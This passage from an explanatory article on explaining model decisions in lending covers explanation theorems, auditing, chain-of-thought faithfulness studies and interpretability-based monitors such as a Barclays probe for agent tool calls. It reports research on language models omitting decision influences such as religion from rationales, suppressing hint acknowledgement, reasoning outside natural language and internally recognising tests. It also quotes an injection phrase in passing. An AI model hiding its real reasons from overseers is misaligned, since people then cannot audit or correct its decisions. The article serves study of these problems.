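| Anchor that holds for all the cases it covers | – | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

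An *anchor* is a rule such as "income below $50,000 and at least two missed payments", together with the share of the people it covers who get the same decision. If that share is 100%, everyone the rule covers is certain to get that decision. At 95%, a deep enough tree can place the exceptions around any particular people, so a given applicant's decision is uncertain. A nearest counterfactual is similarly informative because it guarantees that every closer application gets the original decision. Most counterfactual software doesn't give this guarantee, though the solvers described earlier can for some models.

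The proof for SHAP is less obvious, because SHAP uses outputs from well beyond the applicant's neighbourhood. Her scores depend on the model's overall average and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with her. A tree of unlimited depth can put a tiny box around every other applicant and give each box any output. It can then adjust its outputs elsewhere to restore the average, so her scores stay the same whatever outputs the others get.

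SHAP fails this test even for additive models if their curves can have any number of steps. For an additive model, SHAP gives the height of each curve at the applicant's value, relative to the curve's average. These values describe only one point on each curve, whereas a bank that publishes the model reveals the curves in full.

### Checking explanations from outside

Customers might try to check a bank's explanations by pooling them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how much data this would take. Their auditor sees a random sample of cases with the decisions and explanations, but cannot run the model. Each explanation is a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model there. An explanation fails if its rule differs from the model's decision for more than a chosen share γ of the people in its region. The auditor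 wants to estimate how many explanations fail.

The difficulty of checking an explanation depends on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. If an explanation covers 1% of applicants, a sample of 50,000 should include about 500 people to check it against. If it covers one in a million, the sample will probably include nobody except the applicant herself, and any rule that matches the decision on her application will pass.

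Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing procedure, some model and set of explanations will give it at least a one-in-three chance of an inaccurate estimate unless the sample is larger than

*c*₀ / ( ε λ^(1 − *c*₁ε) )

where ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. For small ε, the required sample therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The proof constructs models with different failure rates that look identical to an auditor who sees only a few cases per region. The researchers also give a procedure that succeeds with a sample roughly proportional to 1/λ, so large regions make auditing feasible.

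The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when there are many features. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives points on the middle one a different output. An explanation that uses a straight boundary for a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is about one person in 1.2 billion. Real lending data need not have this structure, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features. Their result does not cover SHAP, which has no clear region to check.

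A company may have reasons to give misleading explanations. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a bank has an incentive to give a rejected applicant reasons she can't contest, because she could use the true ones to prove discrimination in court. The bank also controls the explanation software's settings and could explain a different model from the one that made the decision. Yadav and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which researchers manipulated explanations using a practical amount of computing.

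They propose a cryptographic remedy. The bank first publishes a *commitment*, a string of characters that ties the bank to one model without revealing its weights. With each decision, the bank sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the customer verify that the explanation was computed correctly from that model. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number used to choose LIME's made-up cases, so the bank cannot pick convenient ones. For neural networks with standard LIME, creating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

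This would stop a bank from swapping models or altering the results. But the bank could still choose favourable settings before committing to them, unless a regulator fixed them. A correctly computed explanation can also be uninformative. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors of complex models need more access, which could let them run the model on new cases.

### How much the theorems cover

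These theorems are mostly about what a reader can guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues' *p* and *q* are the lowest chances over all possible models, and Günther and colleagues rule out a model only if it is certain to be wrong. An applicant deciding whether to pay off debt could reasonably accept advice that is usually right. Model D is possible, but few lenders would expect to train a model with a wiggle at exactly one customer's debt.

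Bilodeau and colleagues have one average-case result. They consider the functions *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x* and choose *a* at random from a bell curve. For some comparison groups, the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and half of these functions. This is weak evidence about credit models, which are not chosen at random from a set of formulas. Their experiments on trained networks are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice, though the tabular datasets were small and standard.

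Günther and colleagues study tables, not text or images, and their SHAP result for trees assumes that two applicants almost never have exactly the same value for a feature. But many applicants have the same number of missed payments or type of housing. They also show that SHAP can be informative when outputs are constant within the cells of a known grid, which suggests that the result for trees may not apply to data made up of counts and categories.

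Günther and colleagues prove that the methods that fail for one explanation also fail for any finite number of explanations, although their proof for anchors requires that the anchors don't overlap. They leave open whether many explanations could make some models *unlikely*, which is closer to how a validator would use explanations.

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can reply that real models are simpler than those the theorems allow. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that this simplicity is why gradients and LIME did better on tabular data. But ordinary models are not always smooth. Günther and colleagues show a random forest whose decision changes back after a very small move away from a counterfactual.

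A limit on complexity may also be too loose to help. A model that adds up 300 trees of six questions each can be rewritten as a single tree up to 1,800 questions deep, and knowing that limit would tell an applicant almost nothing. The reply is therefore more useful to the bank, which can test how its model behaves, than to an applicant who has only the explanation.

### What a company could add

Günther and colleagues recommend giving people information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation. One option is a *stability bound*, which limits how quickly the explanation changes within a stated distance of the applicant. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of debt, then

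| *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) − slope × (*y* − *x*) | ≤ (β / 2) × (*y* − *x*)²

where *x* is her current debt, *y* is her new debt and everything else stays the same.

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that risk rises by 1 point per $1,000 at her current debt. It also guarantees that within $5,000 of that debt, this slope changes by at most 0.1 points for every $1,000 change in debt. If she pays off $4,000, her predicted risk is 19%, with an error of at most ½ × 0.1 × 4² = 0.8 points. Her risk would therefore be between 18.2% and 19.8%, below the 20% cutoff. A bank using model D could not truthfully give this guarantee, because that model's slope falls from 1 to 0 within a few hundred dollars.

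A limit on steepness can make a counterfactual more useful. Suppose the bank tells her that with debts of $12,000 her risk would have been 17%, and that risk never changes by more than 1 percentage point per $1,000 of debt. She can then work out that any debt between $9,000 and $15,000 would keep her risk below 20%, though it could be exactly 20% at either end of that range. The bank has to tell her the 17% figure as well as the decision, because she could not work out the range from "approved" alone.

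The output of a tree-based model changes in jumps, so there is no useful limit on its steepness. For these models, the bank could report a *stability radius*, which Yadav and colleagues define as the largest distance an application can move in any direction without changing the decision. A single radius for all customers would be nearly useless, because a tiny change could alter the decision for someone just above the cutoff. With a separate radius for each applicant, she would know how far she was from a different decision, but not which changes would lead to it.

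## Explaining the output of language models

The models discussed so far take a fixed list of features and return a number or a category, whereas a language model reads and writes text. Suppose the bank gives a language model the applicant's covering letter and bank statements, and asks it to recommend a decision and draft the reply. The applicant still wants to know why the bank refused her, but the earlier methods are hard to apply.

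### Long inputs, open-ended outputs and many steps

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every possible set of features, and if each word of a 500-word letter counts as a feature, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ sets. Software can sample these sets, as it does for tables, but the analyst still has to decide what replaces a missing word. There is no average word to use, and deleting a word can change the meaning of the rest. Without "not", for example, "I have not missed a payment" means the opposite.

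Attribution scores divide a number among the parts of the input. When a model makes a recommendation, that number can be the probability that its next word is "decline". For a drafted letter, there is no obvious number to use, because the letter has hundreds of words, each with its own probability, and the model could have expressed the same decision in many other ways.

The problem grows with *agents*, language models that work through a task in steps and decide at each step whether to answer or call an external tool, such as a credit-record search. Tatsat and Shater (2026), of the quantitative analytics team at Barclays, point out in *Beyond the Black Box* that the result of each step becomes part of the next step's input, so an early mistake can alter the rest of the task. If the bank's agent skips the credit search at step 2, its recommendation at step 9 may still follow from everything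 it has read, and an explanation of step 9 alone would miss the error.

Researchers mostly explain language models in two other ways, by reading the *written rationale* (the explanation a model generates in ordinary language) or by studying the computation inside the network.

### Changing one fact

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. This text is easy to produce and read, and it can address almost any question. But the model generates it in the same way as any other text, so it may not match what produced the decision.

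One way to test a model's rationale for a decision is to change a single fact in the input and check whether the rationale mentions that fact's effect on the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automates this test for seven models on loan, hiring and university admissions decisions.

1. A separate language model reads a few applications and suggests attributes that might matter, such as religion or formal writing.
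2. Software writes two versions of each application that differ only in that attribute.
3. The tested model decides both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. Where the two decisions differ, another language model checks whether the reasoning cited the attribute as a justification.

Let *b* be the number of applicants the model approves only with the attribute, *c* the number it approves only without it, and *N* the number of pairs. The attribute's effect is (*b* − *c*) / *N*. Arcuschin and colleagues report a hidden influence if *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cites the attribute in at most 30% of the changed decisions.

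Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate for 2,500 loan applicants was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it rejected the applicant, but said creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved the applicant. A loan officer who saw only one of these explanations would probably have found it reasonable.

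In the hiring test, several models favoured women or candidates whose names suggested they were Black by roughly 3 to 5 points, usually without citing sex or race. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points. The other six models cited Spanish too often for the researchers to count it as a hidden factor, so rationales do sometimes mention factors that affect the decision.

These effects are small, and about a third of those reported have confidence intervals that include zero. Some decisions may also change by chance when a language model runs again. For example, 220 changes in one direction and 128 in the other would give an effect of 3.7 points, but many of the 348 changes might have nothing to do with religion. In those cases, a rationale that doesn't mention religion isn't leaving anything out, so 12.4% may understate how often the model cites religion when it affects the decision.

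A bank could run this test on its own model without access to the internals. For a single applicant, it could submit her application several times with the sentence and several times without it.

### Planting a hint

Another test plants a hint in a question and checks whether the reasoning admits to using it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice exam questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of several hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that answer, and calculated

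faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The text hints changed 10,276 answers. Young used two classifiers on the reasoning. The main one, a language model, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted a keyword match as sufficient and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of language models.

| Hint | Main judge | Keywords, then panel |
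|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question include this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap for the professor suggests that the reasoning often mentioned the opinion without giving it as a reason for the answer. A loan officer could easily miss that distinction. The main judge's rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

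Young set out to extend a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which had found faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Any single faithfulness rate that a vendor quotes therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

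It also matters whether users see the reasoning or only the final answer. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the final answer in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, so they had little reason to discuss the hint again. Either way, a bank that stores only the final answers loses most of this evidence.

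A model's explanation may mention a planted hint and still omit something else that influenced the answer. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. He also describes experiments that cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the written steps varied considerably between tasks.

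An incomplete rationale can still be useful for monitoring. If the rationale for a loan decision mentions the applicant's religion, the bank has good reason to investigate, but leaving religion out is weak evidence that it had no effect. Fluent rationales can also persuade people to accept wrong answers, so the bank cannot rely on its loan officers to notice what is missing.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

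Rationales may be less informative for newer models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, although OpenAI researchers said the original news report had caused undue alarm. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The tests above used older models, so their rates may be too high for current ones.

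Some of the missing information can be found inside the network. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which simple classifiers read a model's internal state before it had written any reasoning. The classifiers predicted whether the model would use a hint, and they did so as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought.

### Finding and altering internal features

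A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things, so reading the list directly reveals little. The study of these internal computations is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations *h*:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

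Here σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. If a probe can identify the letters that mention religion, the activations contain information about religion. The model may still not use this information in its loan decision.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate the activations into recognisable parts. It converts *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from *z*. Training typically minimises

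‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*z*ᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of *z* at zero. Each entry is an *internal feature*, a pattern inside the network rather than a field on the application form. Researchers or another language model label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

To find out whether an internal feature affects the output, researchers alter it and let the model continue. Suppose a feature labelled "minority religion" is active while the model reads an application. Setting it to zero lowers the probability of approval from 60% to 45%, while setting randomly chosen features to zero changes almost nothing. The researchers have evidence that this feature raised the probability for this applicant. They can trace a *circuit*, a path from the input through the network to the output, by checking which later features change.

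This can reveal an influence that the rationale omits, but it explains only part of the computation. The feature's label might be wrong or too narrow, and other patterns might carry the same information. Setting a feature to zero can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, much like the impossible applicants that SHAP creates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists further problems, including features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. It also lists false confidence from partial understanding as a risk.

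*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method that turns activations directly into sentences. One language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. A description scores well if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This rewards informative descriptions but does not explicitly reward faithful ones, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

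### The Barclays monitor and other uses

Tatsat and Shater built a monitor that reads an agent's activations just before each action. One probe predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and another predicts whether the tool call is low, medium or high risk. Looking up a share price is low risk, for example, while sending an email or changing a password is high risk. Their design would let a company pause an agent that seemed to need a tool but was about to answer without one, or require approval for a risky action.

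They trained the probes on public records of agents' tasks from the chip company NVIDIA and tested them on two open-weight models.

| Predicting whether a step needs a tool | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on sparse-autoencoder features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Probe on raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |

About half the steps needed a tool, so both probes did much better than guessing. The probe on raw activations was more accurate, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the other one because an auditor can see which internal features led to a warning. It is less clear whether seeing these features would help. The strongest ones for tool need in GPT-OSS had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", from which an auditor could learn little about why a particular step needed a tool.

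The risk probe's 90.3% accuracy on GPT-OSS is only slightly higher than the 88.8% a monitor would have scored by labelling every call low risk, since 876 of the 987 tool calls in the test were low risk. Of the 69 high-risk calls, the probe identified 49 and labelled 17 low risk. In one trading task from a different benchmark, the probe rated all five steps high risk, including two that only looked up information.

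Tatsat and Shater also set the most important features to zero. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features reversed the tool-need probe's prediction in four of ten test steps. For Gemma, removing 200 reversed it in only one of ten. Because they changed only the probe's input and not the agent's own computation, the test shows which features the monitor relies on, but not whether those features cause the agent to call a tool.

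Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, describes the monitor as a research setup, so the article does not show that Barclays supervises live agents this way. An earlier paper from the same team, *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), applied methods based on model internals to credit risk analysis, bias detection and false statements by language models. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) used autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for its Gemma 2 model, so finance researchers do not have to train their own. All these methods need access to a model's activations, which a bank usually does not have when it rents the model from a vendor.

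Model developers already use methods that examine a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test without writing this in its output. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team also investigates incidents in which its models misbehaved. The team has largely shifted from trying to understand whole networks to safety work that should be useful sooner, and Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Businesses are therefore unlikely to soon get a complete account of how their language models reach decisions.

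### How far proofs reach

Nobody appears to have proved a sufficient set for a language model of commercial size. Exact solvers ran out of time or memory on Boumazouza and colleagues' seven-layer image network, and GPT-OSS 20B is far larger, with about 20 billion adjustable numbers.

Even with faster solvers, a sufficient set for the applicant's letter might have to contain almost the whole letter. The set would have to guarantee the decision whatever words replaced the rest, and those words could include "Ignore everything else and approve this loan". Researchers would first need to define which replacements to allow, as they do when they choose a comparison group for SHAP.

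A company can get a narrower guarantee by moving the final calculation out of the language model, as the insurer does when it leaves the decision on a claim to a scorecard. Young describes a similar method that translates a question into a computer program and runs it to get the answer. The program is a faithful explanation of the calculation, but someone still has to check the figures that the language model put into it.

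### Citations and activity logs

Companies often offer source citations or activity logs as explanations. Both are useful records, but neither explains why the model produced its output.

| Record | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | Reasons in the model's words | Whether those reasons affected the output |
| Internal evidence | Patterns in the network and the effects of altering them | The rest of the computation |
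| Source citation | A document to check a statement against | Whether the model relied on it, and why it chose it |
| Activity log | The agent's actions and their order | Why the agent took them |

Suppose the bank's assistant tells the applicant that its policy excludes people with two missed payments, and cites page 12. She can check whether page 12 contains that rule, but not whether the model used the rule to decide her case or found it after the decision to refuse her. The bank could remove page 12 and run the model again. If the decision changes, the page affected it. If the decision stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model might have found the same rule elsewhere.

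A genuine citation can also lead to a bad source. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models' trust in a source depended on how the source described its methods and barely changed when its statistics were impossible. Turning on written reasoning did not correct this in the four models that could answer with or without it.

An activity log helps people find the step where an agent went wrong. In the earlier example, it would show that the agent never searched the applicant's credit record. The bank would still not know whether the model failed to detect that it needed the record, or detected the need and answered anyway. Tatsat and Shater's tool-need probe is meant to help distinguish these cases, although it missed about a quarter of the steps that needed a tool.

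## How explanations are tested on people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of explanations into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Software calculates how often a rule matches the model's outputs |
| Human-grounded | People doing a simplified task | Online workers use explanations to predict the model's outputs |
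| Application-grounded | Real users doing their real task | Loan officers decide applications with the model's help |

Functionally grounded tests take little time and money, but they depend on the other two levels because a high fidelity score is useful only if people do better with explanations that score well. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend these tests mainly for kinds of model already validated in experiments with people. Application-grounded tests give the most direct evidence but take the most time and money. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes studies with e-commerce fraud specialists as time-consuming.

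### The simulation test

In a *simulation test*, people use an explanation to predict what the model will output. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two versions. In forward simulation, people see a case and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to get a different one. A correct answer matches what the model would do, even if the model is wrong.

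In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues ran a forward simulation test with 200 graduates in the UK and US, who received £3 each.

1. Participants read the instructions and took a comprehension check. Software then assigned them at random to one of four groups.
2. In 20 training rounds, they saw a jagged line with a heatmap over it and predicted whether "the AI" would label it A or B. After each prediction they learned the label.
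3. In 20 test rounds, they did the same without learning the label.
4. They described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated the explanations.

The main measure was the share of test predictions that matched the AI's label. Each line contained a peak (A) or a valley (B) hidden among random bumps of similar size. The heatmap showed where to look but not whether a peak or a valley was there, so nobody could read the answer from it.

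Baer and colleagues set the labels themselves instead of using a real model, so they knew exactly where a correct heatmap should point. They showed one group correct heatmaps. For the other groups, they moved the highlighted region sideways so that it only partly overlapped the peak or valley.

| Overlap with the true region | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
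| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Participants would score 50% by guessing. People who saw the two least accurate heatmaps did clearly worse than those who saw correct ones, and nobody in those two groups scored above 75%. The difference between the 100% and 85% groups was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better. Among participants who saw correct heatmaps, some did very well and others did little better than guessing.

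In this experiment, raising the overlap from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference to users, so developers who compete on faithfulness scores may be making improvements that don't help users. But the task was artificial, and accuracy could start to matter at a quite different level for loan applications.

People can predict a model's output without being able to explain it. Some participants predicted the labels accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the model was using.

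A bank testing SHAP in this way would have to be careful about what it showed people. The first applicant's scores add up to 15 percentage points, so anyone who knows that the average risk is 8% can add the two to get her 23%. A better question would be what the model would output if she cleared her debt. That question would have revealed the loan officer's misreading of "debt +5". Even if most officers got it wrong, the bank couldn't conclude that the display was confusing, because SHAP scores often don't contain the answer.

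### The decision test

An officer who can predict the model perfectly may still not know when to overrule it. A *decision test* measures whether people make better decisions with the model's help. At the bank, it could work like this:

1. The bank picks past applications whose outcomes it knows, including some that the model got wrong.
2. It assigns loan officers at random to groups that will see different kinds of help.
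3. Each officer reads an application and records a first decision.
4. The officer sees the model's recommendation and, in some groups, an explanation.
5. The officer records a final decision, and the bank compares it with what the borrower did.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. Twenty asked participants to decide before seeing the advice, and four showed the advice from the start (some did both). Asking first lets researchers see who changed their mind. But most workplace software shows its recommendation immediately, and people who have already chosen an answer may treat advice differently.

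Choosing the test cases is difficult too. The bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them, so the cases with known outcomes include few of the people it would normally refuse. Officers might do well on these cases and badly on the full range of applicants.

### AI-only support and placebo explanations

Suppose officers are right 70% of the time on their own, and 80% of the time when they see the model's recommendations with explanations. The recommendations alone might account for the whole improvement. To find out, the bank needs a group with *AI-only support*, which sees the recommendations without explanations. If that group also scores 80%, the explanations did not improve accuracy.

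An explanation might also change people's behaviour just by being there. Extra text can make a recommendation look well considered, or make the reader slow down. Researchers can control for this with a *placebo explanation*, which looks like an explanation but gives no new information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used chess puzzles in which the computer recommended a move. The placebo was "This move is the most advantageous", which players already knew because the computer had recommended it. The useful explanation was that the pawn would attack the king and the rook at once.

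The same researchers ran a second experiment for *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), in which 189 people chose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answers. One group also got useful explanations, for example that people with long lives should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group got placebo explanations, for example that claiming at 70 gives this person the most in the long run. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

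| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

The useful explanations clearly beat the placebos (*p* = 0.0025). The evidence that they were better than giving no explanation was weaker, with *p* = 0.07 for the size of people's errors and *p* = 0.04 for the bonuses they earned for accuracy. Reporting only the comparison with placebos would have made the explanations look better than they were, so a good test needs both controls.

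This experiment tested whether people learned a task using explanations that the researchers wrote by hand. It shows how the controls work, but it is not evidence about SHAP or any other method in this field.

A fair placebo should also be about as long and as confident as the real explanation, and it should not be false. Shymanski and colleagues consider misleading explanations a poor baseline because they could make people do worse, which would make almost any real explanation look good by comparison.

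### Measuring reliance

Suppose two groups of loan officers each make 100 decisions about the same applications. One group sees only the model's advice, and the other also sees explanations. The model's advice is right 80 times, and the officers' first decisions are right 72 times in each group.

| First decision | Model's advice | Cases | Right in the end, AI-only | Right in the end, with explanations |
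|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 | 81 |

Researchers calculate several measures from results like these.

| Measure | Formula | AI-only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right final decisions / all decisions | 81% | 81% |
| Overreliance | wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice | 14/20 = 70% | 18/20 = 90% |
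| Underreliance | right advice rejected / all right advice | 5/80 = 6% | 1/80 = 1% |
| Rightly switching to the AI | switches to right advice / cases where only the AI was right at first | 15/20 = 75% | 19/20 = 95% |
| Rightly keeping one's own answer | right answers kept / cases where only the officer was right at first | 6/12 = 50% | 2/12 = 17% |

Researchers call the last two measures *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*. About half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use them.

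Accuracy is the same in both groups because the explanations led the officers to accept more good advice and more bad advice, and the two effects cancelled out. The bank might not notice this until the model got worse. If the model's advice were right only 60% of the time and the officers still accepted good and bad advice at the same rates, accuracy would be 68% with AI-only support and 63% with explanations.

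Some studies report only how often people agree with the AI, not whether its advice was good. Agreement here rises from 89% to 97%, which a vendor could present as greater acceptance of the system.

Researchers also define these measures differently. In one formula, Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as the number of right answers changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. By that formula, overreliance with AI-only support is 6/32, or 19%, instead of 70%. Anyone comparing two studies has to check the formula first. According to *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024), researchers took up user studies so quickly, and with so little guidance, that their findings are hard to compare.

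The most important measures can also rest on very few decisions. Only 12 of the 100 cases show whether officers keep a right answer when the model is wrong, and a more accurate model would leave even fewer such cases. Researchers can add more cases that the model gets wrong, but participants may then notice that the model is unreliable and trust it less than they would at work.

For numerical estimates, researchers can use the *weight of advice*:

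weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an officer first puts an applicant's risk at 13%, sees the model's estimate of 23% and settles on 18%, the officer has moved 5 of the 10 percentage points toward the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means the officer ignored the model, and 1 means the officer adopted its estimate. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's. It doesn't show whether the officer was right to change the estimate.

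### When satisfaction and performance diverge

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than testing what they do with it. In the Social Security experiment, people who got useful explanations and people who got placebos gave the AI agent ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, even though the placebo group made larger errors. People's satisfaction with the agent was also almost unrelated to how well they did (*r* = −0.07 with their errors, where 0 means no relationship).

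Answers to other survey questions were more closely related to people's errors. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (*r* = −0.39). But they answered the survey after the test, when they had already seen their errors and bonuses, so many of them may have based their answers on their scores. The placebo group was no more satisfied with the practice than the group that got no explanation, contrary to one of the researchers' predictions.

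Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings matched their ability to predict the AI only when the heatmaps were fully correct. Companies usually can't check how accurate their explanations are, so they can't tell when to trust the ratings. Baer and colleagues adapted their questions from a popular satisfaction scale that, they note, nobody has properly validated.

Shymanski and colleagues describe several earlier experiments with similar results. In a small study by Eiband and colleagues, placebo explanations raised people's trust in a nutrition app as much as real ones did. Chromik and colleagues found that people who had seen explanations of single decisions overrated their understanding of the model, and lowered their ratings after taking a test on it. Buçinca and colleagues found that neither people's opinions nor their scores in a simulation test were good predictors of how well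 they made decisions with an AI, so a bank can't replace a decision test with a simulation test.

Trust can diverge from performance because trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, while relying on the system well requires judging each case separately. Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no choice.

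Ratings are still useful for some purposes. Loan officers who find an explanation confusing or irritating will probably stop reading it, so it won't help them even if it is accurate.

### How rare the tests are

Three recent reviews counted tests of explanations on people, and their numbers look contradictory.

| Review | Papers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable AI | 128 tested explanations on people (0.7%) |
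| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine-learning conferences | 11% included user studies and 56% claimed to test faithfulness |
| Pičulin and colleagues | 607 that included user studies | Most had serious weaknesses |

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the database Scopus for papers on explainable or interpretable AI. They kept those whose title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". They read the remaining 253 papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest had tested an explanation on people and 109 had not.

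The second filter was too narrow because it left out "participants" and "user study", the most common name for such a test. Baer and colleagues' abstract mentions a "user study (N = 200)" but contains none of the required pairs of words, so the search would have missed the paper. It would also have missed any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, Smith, one of the researchers, explains that they needed a single, repeatable search that would not return too many irrelevant papers.

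Other reviews confirm that the search missed many papers with user studies. Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, had already found 220 by July 2022. The 18,254 papers also include many that were not meant to help a reader, such as those that use SHAP to analyse scientific data. The 0.7% figure is therefore best treated as a minimum. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people.

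Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify papers, so their count of user studies did not depend on the wording of abstracts. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). The sample was small, and an error rate of 12% is large compared with a result of 11%. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so their figures describe machine-learning research. In that field, a paper is about five times as likely to claim a test of faithfulness as to include a user study.

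Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, examined 607 papers. They included only papers with a user study, so their sample shows the quality of such studies but not how common they are. Most of the studies lacked basic safeguards such as a comparison with a baseline or a placebo, a discussion of limitations, or enough detail for others to repeat the work. Most also used participants and settings that bore little resemblance to real ones.

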